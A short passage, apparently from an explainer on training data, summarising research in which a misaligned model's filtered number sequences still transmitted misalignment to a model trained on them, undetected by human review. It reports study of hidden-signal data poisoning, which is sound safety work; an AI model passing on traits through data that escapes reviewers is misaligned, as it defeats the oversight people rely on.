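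Leaving out unsafe examples avoids these triggers, but only if a reviewer can recognise the examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a broadly misaligned model wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a person checking them would probably have found nothing to mark as bad.
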